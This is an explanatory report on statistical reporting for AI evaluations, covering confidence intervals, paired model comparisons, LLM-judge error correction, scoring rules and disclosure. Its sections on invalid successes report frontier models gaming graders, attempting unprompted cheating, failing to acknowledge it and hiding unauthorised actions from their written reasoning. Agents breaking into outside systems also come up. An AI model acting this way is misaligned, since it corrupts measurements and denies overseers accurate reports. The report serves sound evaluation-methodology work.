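Neither standard error requires special software. For similar items, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) averages the trials on each item and divides the standard deviation of these averages by √n. For the fixed items, the institute computes the variance among the trials on each item (dividing by K − 1 rather than K), averages these variances, divides by the total number of trials and takes the square root. This second calculation needs at least two trials per item. ISED's model answered each question once, so nobody can separate B from W in its results.

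Evaluators can also use the formulas to decide whether to add trials or items. In the example, one trial per item would give a half-width of 9.6 points for similar items. Five trials per item reduce it to 7.0, but even an unlimited number would leave it at 6.2, because more trials do not reduce B. Doubling the number of items while keeping five trials per item reduces it to 5.0.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove W. An answer the model would get right 60% of the time may become right every time, and one it would get right 40% of the time may become wrong every time. The variation then moves from W into B, where more trials can't reduce it. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the smallest achievable variance.

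Treating related questions as independent can also make the standard error too small. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions made up of 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points with the questions treated as independent and 1.62 points with them grouped by problem. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, grouping tripled the standard error. An institute that tests hacking on 50 programs with only 20 kinds of flaw should group the results by flaw and report both counts.

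#### Which one to report

In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) recommends benchmark accuracy when the benchmark itself is of interest, for example when comparing two models on the same problems, and generalized accuracy when the problems represent a wider population of tasks. Ye gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 50% in every run, so its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty, but on 100 new problems of the same kind it could easily score 42% or 58%.

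Institutes usually want to draw conclusions about tasks beyond the test, so generalized accuracy is usually the relevant measure. However, its formula assumes that the items are a random sample from a larger population, and institutes rarely choose items that way. Engineers who write 50 hacking programs choose flaws they know how to build, so "similar items" means other programs that the same engineers might have written. An interval of 53% to 67% for those programs may not hold for the software that a hospital runs. Institutes can at least describe how they chose the items and publish both intervals, since both come from the same data.

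ISED's definition refers to similar questions, so its interval is for generalized accuracy. The Network asks for uncertainty without saying which kind, so two institutes could follow its guidance on identical results and publish interval half-widths of 3.3 and 7.0 points.

### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues propose a more elaborate method for estimating generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model (a set of equations, not an AI system). It assigns each LLM a capability and each question a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the probability of a correct answer, through a curve that stays between 0% and 100%. The model is "mixed" because it treats each LLM's capability as a single value to estimate, and question difficulties as draws from a distribution whose spread the software estimates.

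The team tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 LLMs on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). When its assumptions fit the data, the mixed model gave about the same scores as plain averaging, with narrower intervals. According to NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, some pairs of LLMs may differ significantly on GPQA-Diamond in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A table of scores from that test could therefore support the claim that one model did better than another on these questions without supporting the claim that it is better at questions like these.

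The method also estimates how difficult each question is. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 LLMs than physics or biology questions, and the question-writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for the LLMs. An institute could use these estimates to find faulty questions before it publishes a score.

The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. Arawjo points out that Keller and colleagues analyse only right-or-wrong scores and acknowledge that very small benchmarks limit what such methods can do. An institute with one model and 50 items would probably gain little from them. Mixed models are also less transparent, because readers need the results for each item to check them, whereas they can check a Wilson interval with a calculator. Institutes that use a mixed model should publish the simpler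 interval beside it.

### Comparing two models

ISED warns against ranking its second model (87 correct answers, interval 79% to 92%) above its first (interval 74% to 89%) because the intervals overlap. Overlap is a poor test of a difference because it doesn't account for whether the two models answered the same questions correctly.

Suppose model A answers 78 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 88. Wilson's formula gives 69% to 85% for A and 80% to 93% for B, so the intervals overlap. Now suppose the results for each question are as follows:

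| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 77 | 1 |
| A wrong | 11 | 11 |

The 88 questions on which the models scored the same carry no information about which is better. Their scores differed on the other 12, and 11 of those favoured B. If the models were equally good, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss. The chance of 11 or 12 heads in 12 tosses is 13/4,096. Doubling it to allow for a lead in either direction gives p = 26/4,096 ≈ 0.006. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test, and the result is strong evidence that B is better, although the intervals overlap.

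The totals of 78 and 88 are not enough to settle the comparison. If the models had disagreed on 30 questions, with 20 favouring B and 10 favouring A, the totals would be the same but p would be about 0.10. A reader given only the totals can't tell which case applies.

ISED's conclusion about its example is correct, but for a different reason. Scores of 83 and 87 give the strongest evidence of a difference when the higher-scoring model gets right every question the other does, plus four more, and even then p = 0.125. With one trial per question, this test needs a gap of at least six questions, all in one direction, to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, however many questions the evaluation contains.

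A p-value doesn't show how large the difference is, so the report should also give an interval for the difference itself. Miller subtracts A's score from B's on each question and calculates the standard error of these differences. In the first case, this gives a lead of 10 points with an interval of about 3 to 17. If the institute treated the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of questions, the interval would run from just below 0 to 20. Arawjo likewise prefers paired intervals to reading error bars by eye. When each question has several trials, the same method works with the average for each question.

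Paired analysis needs the results for each item, so an outside reader who has only the two scores and their standard errors has to use the wider, unpaired interval. Miller suggests also publishing the correlation between the two models' scores, which lets that reader calculate the paired standard error. This is a useful compromise for an institute that keeps its questions secret, since a single correlation reveals nothing about their content.

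Reports that compare many models can show differences that are due to chance. Among 22 models there are 231 possible pairs, so if all the models were equally good, a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce up to about 12 apparent differences. Evaluators can correct for this by widening the intervals, and Arawjo's software does so automatically. A report should state how many comparisons the institute made, including those it didn't publish.

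It also helps to state in advance how small a difference the test could detect. The Network recommends choosing the number of items with a power analysis, which calculates this. In an example of Miller's, detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 970 questions. With 198 questions and one trial each, the smallest difference detectable at that rate is 13.2 points, and ten trials each would reduce it to 7.5. If an institute with 50 programs finds "no significant difference" between two models, its test may have been too small to detect one.

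### Very few trials

Tests of agents on long tasks often have only about ten trials, because each can take hours. If one model succeeds in 3 of 10 trials and another in 6 of 10, their 95% confidence intervals are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. The second model's success rate is twice as high, but Fisher's exact test, which suits two separate sets of trials, gives p = 0.37. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, an institute would need about 42 trials of each model.

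Perfect scores need an interval too. UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%.

Repeated runs on one simulated network are many trials of a single item, so the interval applies only to that network. One item is not enough to estimate the between-item variance, B, so no calculation can extend the result to other networks. An institute can argue that the network resembles real ones, but that argument would depend on the network's design, not on the number of runs.

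Arawjo's software prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff based only loosely on simulations. The cutoff makes sense for software that researchers use without a statistician. In a government report, however, leaving out the interval would probably make things worse, since readers would see "60%" with no sign of the uncertainty. The best form is the count followed by the interval, as in "6 of 10 runs (31% to 83%)", and a percentage should never appear alone.

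### Consistency across runs

A narrow interval around an average doesn't show whether the model behaves the same way each time. Suppose model A solves 30 of 50 hacking tasks on every trial and never solves the other 20, while model B has a 60% chance of solving each task on any trial. Both average 60%. A company using model A could find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else, but a company using model B couldn't know in advance which attempts would fail.

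NIST's AI 800-2 draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by researchers at Princeton, argues that repeated trials should be a basic requirement because they are the only way to measure consistency, and that reports should give the variance across runs for each task. In their study, the researchers ran each task five times.

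Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define a measure called outcome consistency. For each task, they take the share of trials that succeeded, double it, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the model solves it half the time.

In the hacking example, the model solved 22 programs on all four tries and 9 on none. Suppose it solved 4 of the others once, 7 twice and 8 three times. The 31 programs with the same result on all four tries score 1 each, the 12 it solved once or three times score 0.25 each, and the 7 it solved twice score 0. The average is 34 ÷ 50, or 0.68.

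A model that fails every task has perfect outcome consistency, so the measure means little without the success rate. It also depends on K, the number of trials per program. Model B would score about 0.28 on average with four trials but 0.04 with an unlimited number, because a few trials often agree by chance. An institute that publishes outcome consistency has to state K, and institutes shouldn't compare results that used different values of K.

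Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability, which combines consistency with two other properties, had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. If that holds more widely, a buyer can't assume that a more accurate model will also be more reliable. But two benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers call the findings in their comment to NIST preliminary.

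How much consistency matters depends on the reader. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may care more about consistency than about the average. For an institute worried about misuse, an inconsistent model can be just as dangerous as a consistent one, since an attacker can try again. The institute therefore needs the share of programs that the model can solve at all. The 82% that it solved at least once in four tries is a lower bound on that share, because the model has a 66% chance of failing all four tries on a program that it solves 10% of the time. Ye shows more generally that the results cannot support a useful upper limit when some problems remain unsolved.

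### Errors outside the interval

All of these formulas account for two sources of variation, the choice of items and the randomness of the model's output. In a passage that the Princeton researchers quote, NIST's draft says that the analysis may not cover factors such as prompt format or conditions in the test environment. Errors from these factors don't shrink as the number of items grows, so a test with 10,000 items can have a very narrow interval around the wrong value.

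Elicitation is a major source of uncertainty that confidence intervals don't capture. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard with one scaffold and 78% with another, and a confidence interval around the first score would have given readers no reason to expect the second. An institute can measure part of this uncertainty by running several reasonable prompts and publishing the lowest and highest scores next to the interval. Varying scaffolds takes more effort, so for those readers have to rely mostly on the record of tuning.

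Contamination raises the score instead. A model that saw the questions and answers during training will do better on them than on new ones, so the formula for similar items will give an interval that is too high. ISED suggests keeping some questions private as a control. Suppose the model answers 83 of 100 published questions correctly and 70 of 100 private ones. The 13-point gap has an interval of about 1 to 25 points, which suggests contamination if the two sets are equally difficult.

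Too little elicitation lowers a score and contamination raises it, so the report should state the likely direction of each error. Widening the interval on both sides would hide that information. An LLM judge's errors can go in either direction, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding items does not reduce the part of the error that comes from the judge's tendency to favour particular systems.

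## Reporting how outputs were graded

All of these intervals treat the grader's verdicts as correct. Readers can allow for grading errors only if the report describes the grader and gives its error rates.

### Programs, people and LLM judges

The details that matter depend on what did the grading:

| Grader | What the report should state | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The exact rule, the version of the code, and how many verdicts a person checked and changed | It rejects a right answer in an unexpected form, or accepts output that fits the rule without doing the task |
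| People | How many there were, their expertise and instructions, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements | They read the instructions differently, or know which result the institute expects |
| LLM judge | The rubric, the full prompt, the exact model and settings, the size and selection of the sample that people also graded, and how often the judge agreed with them | It favours longer answers or answers from similar models, or misunderstands its job |

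In the hacking example, a program compares the submitted code with the correct one, so one sentence is enough to state the grading rule. Software repairs are harder to grade. The evaluator wants to know whether the model fixed a fault, but a program checks only whether the new code passes a set of tests. CAISI points out that models sometimes pass the tests without fixing the fault.

People grade outputs that no program can assess. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a joint paper by staff of UK AISI, CAISI and several research organisations, recommends one careful grader for matters of fact and several for matters of judgement, such as whether an answer is harmful. When there are several graders, it suggests measuring their agreement with statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

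An LLM judge works from a rubric that defines each grade. For an explanation of a security flaw, 0 might mean that the answer names the wrong flaw, 1 that it names the right one, and 2 that it also explains the cause. Dubois and colleagues want the rubric to contain everything that defines the grades and the prompt to cover only the procedure. They also warn that a judge sometimes starts doing the task instead of grading the answer, or refuses to assess the content. Refusals could be common in chemical and biological tests, so a report should state how many outputs the judge declined to grade and how the institute handled them.

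The judge's name and version matter as much as the tested model's. Dubois and colleagues say that evaluators must revalidate the whole setup when they change the judge model. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) tried three models as the judge of one task and found that the choice mattered. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), the judge's accuracy also varied with the benchmark and the kind of flaw it was looking for. An agreement rate from one evaluation is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same judge.

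The Network tells evaluators to validate an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges or rubrics. As with most of its instructions, it doesn't tell them to publish the result.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A single agreement rate isn't enough either. Suppose an LLM judge screens 1,000 outputs for harmful advice and flags 100 of them. From a sample that people also graded, the institute knows that the judge catches 90% of true cases (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95% of the rest (its *specificity*). The true number of cases is then about 59:

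| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 53 | 6 | 59 |
| Not harmful | 47 | 894 | 941 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Nearly half of the flagged outputs are false alarms, because harmless outputs are so numerous that the 5% flagged by mistake nearly equal in number the 90% of harmful outputs flagged correctly.

The judge's grades match people's grades on 947 of the 1,000 outputs, or 94.7%. A judge that cleared every output would catch no harmful ones but still match on 941, or 94.1%. The agreement rate also depends on how the institute chose the sample. If it checked 100 flagged outputs and 100 cleared ones to get enough harmful examples, the same judge's rate would be about 76%.

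Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem, and they let a reader correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The flagged outputs consist of the true cases that the judge catches and the other outputs that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

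Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or 5.9%.

The same formula applies when the judge decides whether answers are correct. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates the accuracy of models below 75% and understates the accuracy of models above it. Models with true accuracies of 40% and 80% would score 54% and 78%, which reduces the gap between them from 40 points to 24. A report that compares models should therefore correct the scores before giving the gap between them.

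#### Uncertainty in the correction

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the error in both. If the institute had measured the 90% sensitivity on 100 harmful outputs and the 95% specificity on 100 harmless ones, the 95% interval for the true rate would be 0% to about 10%. The judge's 100 flags would then be compatible with almost no harmful outputs.

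Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because a small error in it affects 941 outputs. If the institute had checked 500 harmless outputs instead of 100, the interval would narrow to about 3% to 9%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with perhaps ten outputs of each kind, to find where further checking would help most.

With a weak judge, the denominator of the formula is small and the correction becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of AI agents that handle transactions, gives the extreme example of a judge that catches only about a fifth of defects. If that judge flagged 10% of outputs, this would imply a true rate of between 29% and 56%, though the paper presents these figures as illustrative because the specificities were assumed. The more reliable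 conclusion is that readers can infer nothing about the true rate from such a judge's flagged rate when it is near zero. If an institute reports that its judge found no harmful outputs, readers need to know the judge's sensitivity before they can be reassured by the result.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which the Network suggests, starts with an estimate from the human verdicts and uses the judge to adjust it. Suppose people grade 300 outputs chosen at random and find that 7% are harmful. The judge flags 12% of those 300 but only 10% of the rest, which suggests that the sample contains, by chance, more harmful outputs than usual. The estimate becomes 7% + (10% − 12%), or 5%. A refined version multiplies the adjustment by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge that doesn't track human verdicts has little influence.

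The choice between the methods depends mainly on where the human verdicts came from. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the outputs people checked differ systematically from those in the test, for example because they came from an earlier evaluation with more harmful outputs. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows for a different share of harmful outputs, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An institute that can check a random sample of the current test's outputs should probably use prediction-powered inference. One that relies on older human verdicts should use the formula and explain why it expects the judge to perform as it did before.

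Sometimes neither method gives a conclusive result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a corrected difference between two experimental conditions with an interval from −15 to +20 points, too wide to support a headline finding. The paper also counts how many verdicts would have to change to remove a difference, which for one comparison was only seven out of 600. Institutes could easily report this count, and a minister would understand it more readily than a specificity figure.

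Whatever method an institute uses, it should publish the uncorrected score and four counts from the human-checked sample: true cases flagged, true cases missed, other outputs flagged, and other outputs cleared. Readers can then redo the correction.

### Scoring rules

A report also needs a field for the rule that turns several trials on an item into one score, because the choice affects what the evaluation measures. In the hacking example, the same 200 verdicts support five scores:

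| Rule | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all trials | 65% | How often a single attempt succeeds |
| Best of four | 82% | Programs the model can solve if someone can retry and see when it has worked |
| Majority of four, ties count as failures | 60% | Programs it solves in at least three tries |
| Majority of four, ties count as successes | 74% | Programs it solves in at least two tries |
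| All four | 44% | Programs it solves every time |

The two majority scores differ by 14 points because the model solved seven programs exactly twice. An odd number of trials avoids ties, but evaluators still have to report whether they took the majority of the answers or of the grades. With multiple-choice questions, some evaluators grade only the model's most common answer, which can give a different result from grading every answer and taking the majority grade.

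A best-of-k score should be reported with the value of k, because more attempts can only raise the score. Taking the best of k attempts also inflates scores when an LLM judge wrongly accepts failures. If a model failed every task but the judge wrongly accepted 5% of its failures, its mean score would be 5%, but its best-of-ten score would be about 40%, since the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰. This figure would be lower if the judge tended to repeat its mistakes on the same tasks, but an institute that combines an LLM judge with a best-of-k rule should still have people check every success it counts.

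The Network recommends the mean for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. A report can give more than one score if it names the rule used for each. If it also publishes the number of successes on each item, readers can convert scores from one rule to another.

### Invalid successes

A grader can apply its rule correctly and still record a meaningless success if the agent didn't do the task as the evaluator intended. CAISI calls this evaluation cheating and divides it into *solution contamination*, where the model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, and *grader gaming*, where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring.

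CAISI searched the logs of its own past evaluations for both. Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, published the results in late 2025 as the share of all logs in which a model succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | Category | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
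| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software vulnerabilities) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The first three rates are low, but they are averages over several models. On SWE-bench Verified, all five cases of grader gaming came from one of the five models, o4-mini, and made up 1% of its 498 tasks. Correcting every model's score by the 0.2% average would therefore be wrong for all five models.

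The 4.8% rate is a share of all logs, and the invalid share of successes is much larger. If the models had solved a fifth of the CVE-Bench tasks, almost a quarter of their successes would have been invalid. CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, and several models exploited the same flaws in a few of them, so the rate mostly reflects those few tasks.

#### How CAISI validated its review

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three LLMs reviewed each transcript using a rubric written for the benchmark, the intended solution, and the original score. Each reviewer gave a confidence from 1 to 10 for every kind of cheating it found, and CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

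People then confirmed each successful case that CAISI reported, so few of them should be false alarms. CAISI acknowledges that its tool may have missed others and doesn't estimate how many, so its figures are lower bounds. Because the tool's sensitivity is unknown, nobody can use the earlier formula to correct the rates upwards.

#### UK AISI's rates

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from 2026, covers five models' attempts at its hacking tasks. All five tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

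| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures aren't comparable with CAISI's. AISI counts attempts, while CAISI's table counts only successes, and CAISI found that attempts were much more common. The definitions also differ. AISI includes any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that the model takes as a shortcut, whether or not it works. CAISI's definition requires the model to solve the task in a way that undermines the measurement. Two institutes could therefore report 12.6% and 0.3% for the same behaviour in a field called "cheating rate". A report needs separate fields for attempts and successes, and it needs to include the institute's definition.

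AISI found its cases with an LLM monitor, which it revised several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on examples that people had identified, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed, but doesn't publish the estimate. AISI too describes its rates as lower bounds. Staff also review transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful case.

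An institute can't replace this work by asking the model what it did. The models AISI tested didn't reliably acknowledge their actions, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

#### Counting invalid successes

An institute that finds invalid successes can count them as failures, discard the trials, or leave them as successes. If reviewers found that 12 of the 130 successes in the hacking example were invalid, the score would be 59% with those trials counted as failures (118 of 200), 63% with them discarded (118 of 188), and 65% with them left as successes (130 of 200).

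The gap can be far larger. METR, which isn't a government body, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR (2026) published three results, all at a reliability of 50%:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
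| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval is very wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

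Counting invalid successes as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task properly, while counting them as successes credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Discarding them removes the hardest tasks if those are the ones on which models cheat. Counting them as failures is the best default for the headline score, since the model didn't do what the evaluator asked. The report should also give the number of invalid successes on each item, so that readers can recalculate the score under another rule.

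Counting trials in which the model cheated as failures is fair only if the model knew the rules. METR believes prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. CAISI admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its own instructions had been inconsistent. Some rules were missing, and others were so broad that they banned reasonable research. CAISI rewrote the instructions, and its review tool then raised fewer false alarms. A report should quote the rules the model received, particularly if the institute failed any trial for breaking them.

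CAISI also recommends that evaluators share their transcripts, or a representative subset if they need to keep some tasks private. If they can't share any, they should describe the settings and how they reviewed the transcripts. One reason for this recommendation is that CAISI learned from other evaluators' posted transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without.

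### Transcript review in the joint paper

In CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the institute says that it contributed lessons from this review to the joint paper with UK AISI. Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps for analysing transcripts with a *scanner*, meaning a program or an LLM that searches them for a pattern. They wrote a guide to doing the analysis and included no checklist for reporting it. Their most direct instruction on reporting is to give statistics for the whole set of transcripts and to use individual examples only as illustrations. Most of what they recommend at each step, however, produces a fact that a report could state:

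| Step | What an institute could report |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Whether it was studying the model or checking that the evaluation worked |
| 2. Prepare the logs | The number of transcripts, the models they came from, and any runs it left out |
| 3. Explore the logs | How many transcripts people read and how they chose them |
| 4. Refine the question | The signs that it counted as evidence of the behaviour |
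| 5. Develop the scanner | The rubric, the model, and whether it read whole transcripts or parts |
| 6. Validate the scanner | The size and selection of the human-checked sample, who graded it and whether they had seen the scanner's verdicts, and the error rates |
| 7. Use the results | Rates with their uncertainty, and a baseline for comparison |

The second step affects the score directly. Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs in their example, and UK AISI's interrupted Zero Energy run showed that readers need to know how many runs were incomplete. At the sixth step, Dubois and colleagues want people to check transcripts the scanner cleared as well as those it flagged, because otherwise nobody can estimate how much it missed.

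In the worked example, the team looked for refusals in hacking tasks. A search for key phrases missed many refusals because models worded them differently, so the team used an LLM to sort responses into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. One researcher labelled the validation set, which was reasonable because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. The LLM matched 99% of the labels.

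Even this example lacks some of the details that a reader would need. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence and give Sonnet 4's accuracy in the next. They describe the validation set as both 25% of the data and 400 transcripts, but 25% of their 1,247-transcript database is about 312. They also used errors from the validation set to improve the rubric, then tested the new version on the same set. Accuracy measured that way would probably be too high, which is also why evaluators shouldn't tune prompts on the items they use for the final score. An institute should test the finished scanner on transcripts that it didn't use during development. Dubois and colleagues don't settle how many transcripts this requires, so for now the report should give the number used and the resulting interval.

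## What reports leave out and who may see it

An LLM judge's prompt may include the correct answer to a question about nerve agents, and the transcript of a hacking trial may contain a working attack. A report with every detail a careful reader wants would therefore also help some attackers. In February 2026 AISI listed the question of what evaluators should and shouldn't share as one of the Network's open questions, and Canada's ISED addressed it in a post on disclosure.

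### Reasons for withholding

The questions and answers in chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tests can amount to instructions for making a weapon or attacking a computer. ISED would also withhold the details of successful jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), because they would show anyone how to attack the tested model. Instructions for modifying a pathogen stay dangerous, but an institute could probably describe a jailbreak once the developer has blocked it, unless the model is open-weight and people are still running old copies.

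Institutes also withhold test items to keep them out of training data. Evaluators sometimes add a canary string, a unique piece of text, to a public test to help detect whether a model trained on it. But ISED points out that public material is hard to keep out of training sets. Withholding only a few questions doesn't help much, because a developer can generate similar questions from the published ones and train on those. ISED concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion, though they still disagree about how much.

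The remaining reason is confidentiality owed to the developer, which ISED's post doesn't discuss. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has a good list of what reports should state, including the system tested, the budget and the checks for cheating, but makes it "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI doesn't explain who decides which concerns are valid. Who decides matters more here than in the other cases because secrecy about training methods mainly protects the developer's business, while secrecy about a nerve agent protects the public.

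### Three audiences

ISED proposes *layered disclosure*, in which the amount of detail depends on who receives it. The right-hand column applies the idea to the hacking example.

| Audience | What ISED would share | The hacking example |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the results, with as little risk of misuse as possible | The score, its interval, the test conditions and the kinds of flaw in the 50 programs |
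| Trusted bodies, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies | More sensitive information, under appropriate controls | The programs, the transcripts and the grading code |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so that it can improve the model | Each way in which the institute got past the safeguards |

ISED doesn't specify the controls or who decides which bodies to trust. The advice on developers also conflicts with the advice on contamination, because detailed findings from a test can reveal its questions to the company most likely to train on them. An institute could reduce this problem by giving the developer transcripts from the tuning items and withholding those from the final items.

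The developer may have seen the final test questions even if they are private, because an institute that tests a model on the company's servers sends every question there. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI offered outside evaluators "zero data retention" on request, meaning it would not keep their data, if this was technically feasible before release. A report that calls its questions private should state whether the developer kept them.

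### What can stand in for withheld items

If an institute can't publish a dataset, ISED wants it to explain how it built and validated the set, and to provide metadata and possibly synthetic examples. For a secret set of chemistry questions, this could look as follows (the details are invented):

> Twelve chemists wrote 641 questions in English between March and June 2026. Two others answered each question without seeing the answer key, and we dropped the 41 questions on which either of them disagreed with the key. Of the remaining 600, 250 are about planning an experiment, 210 about finding out why one failed and 140 about interpreting measurements. We have published 40 further questions about harmless compounds, which the same chemists wrote to the same instructions. The model answered 65% of the secret questions and 70% of the published ones correctly.

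Readers learn from this who wrote the questions, how many faulty ones the review caught and how many the score is based on. The 40 published questions are the most useful part, because anyone with access to the model can run them and check whether the institute's figure is about right. This check is limited because the institute chose the questions, harmless chemistry may be easier than the real subject, and later models may train on them.

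An institute can also prove that it hasn't changed a secret set of questions. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of business AI systems by employees of a company that sells them, describes a private set as "unfalsifiable by the reader". Its partial remedy is to record a hash of the set, the kind of short code that can also identify an open-weight model. The hash must match the recorded one before each evaluation, and any material change to the questions or answers requires a new version and a recorded review.

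An institute that published a hash of its test set with its first report could show a year later that it had tested a newer model on the same questions. The hash would not show whether the questions are good. A single hash should cover the whole set, because someone could work out a short answer from its own hash by trying likely candidates.

### Access terms and conflicts of interest

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* divides evaluators' conflicts of interest into financial, political and ideological ones. The 2026 paper recommends disclosure and recusal for financial conflicts, and describes the others as harder to identify and contain. Political conflicts are probably the bigger concern for government institutes. Even if their staff own no shares in a developer, their ministry may want the domestic AI industry to do well.

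The terms of access can bias a report too, and they are easier to write down. The best-documented examples come from *embedded evaluators*, outsiders whom a company gives roughly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as its own employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest that a detailed report could summarise these terms and explain how they limited the evaluators. METR has worked under three different sets of terms:

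| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How Anthropic monitors its own AI agents | Why OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Time | One person for three weeks | Six days, with the non-profit Redwood Research | Eleven weeks, equal to about 2.5 full-time staff |
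| Developer's power over the text | No approval needed, but METR removed some context without marking each omission | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

The dates and staffing in the last column come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

A reader needs to know who chose the date of a test. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer arranging reviews case by case may be more willing to agree to one when it expects good results. Knowing the date in advance also gives the developer time to prepare. For a test before release, the launch date may determine when the institute has to stop testing.

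The length of access matters because evidence can arrive late. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026), they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data. A report written after two days would have rested on less evidence, and readers could have judged this only if it stated the dates of access and what data was missing.

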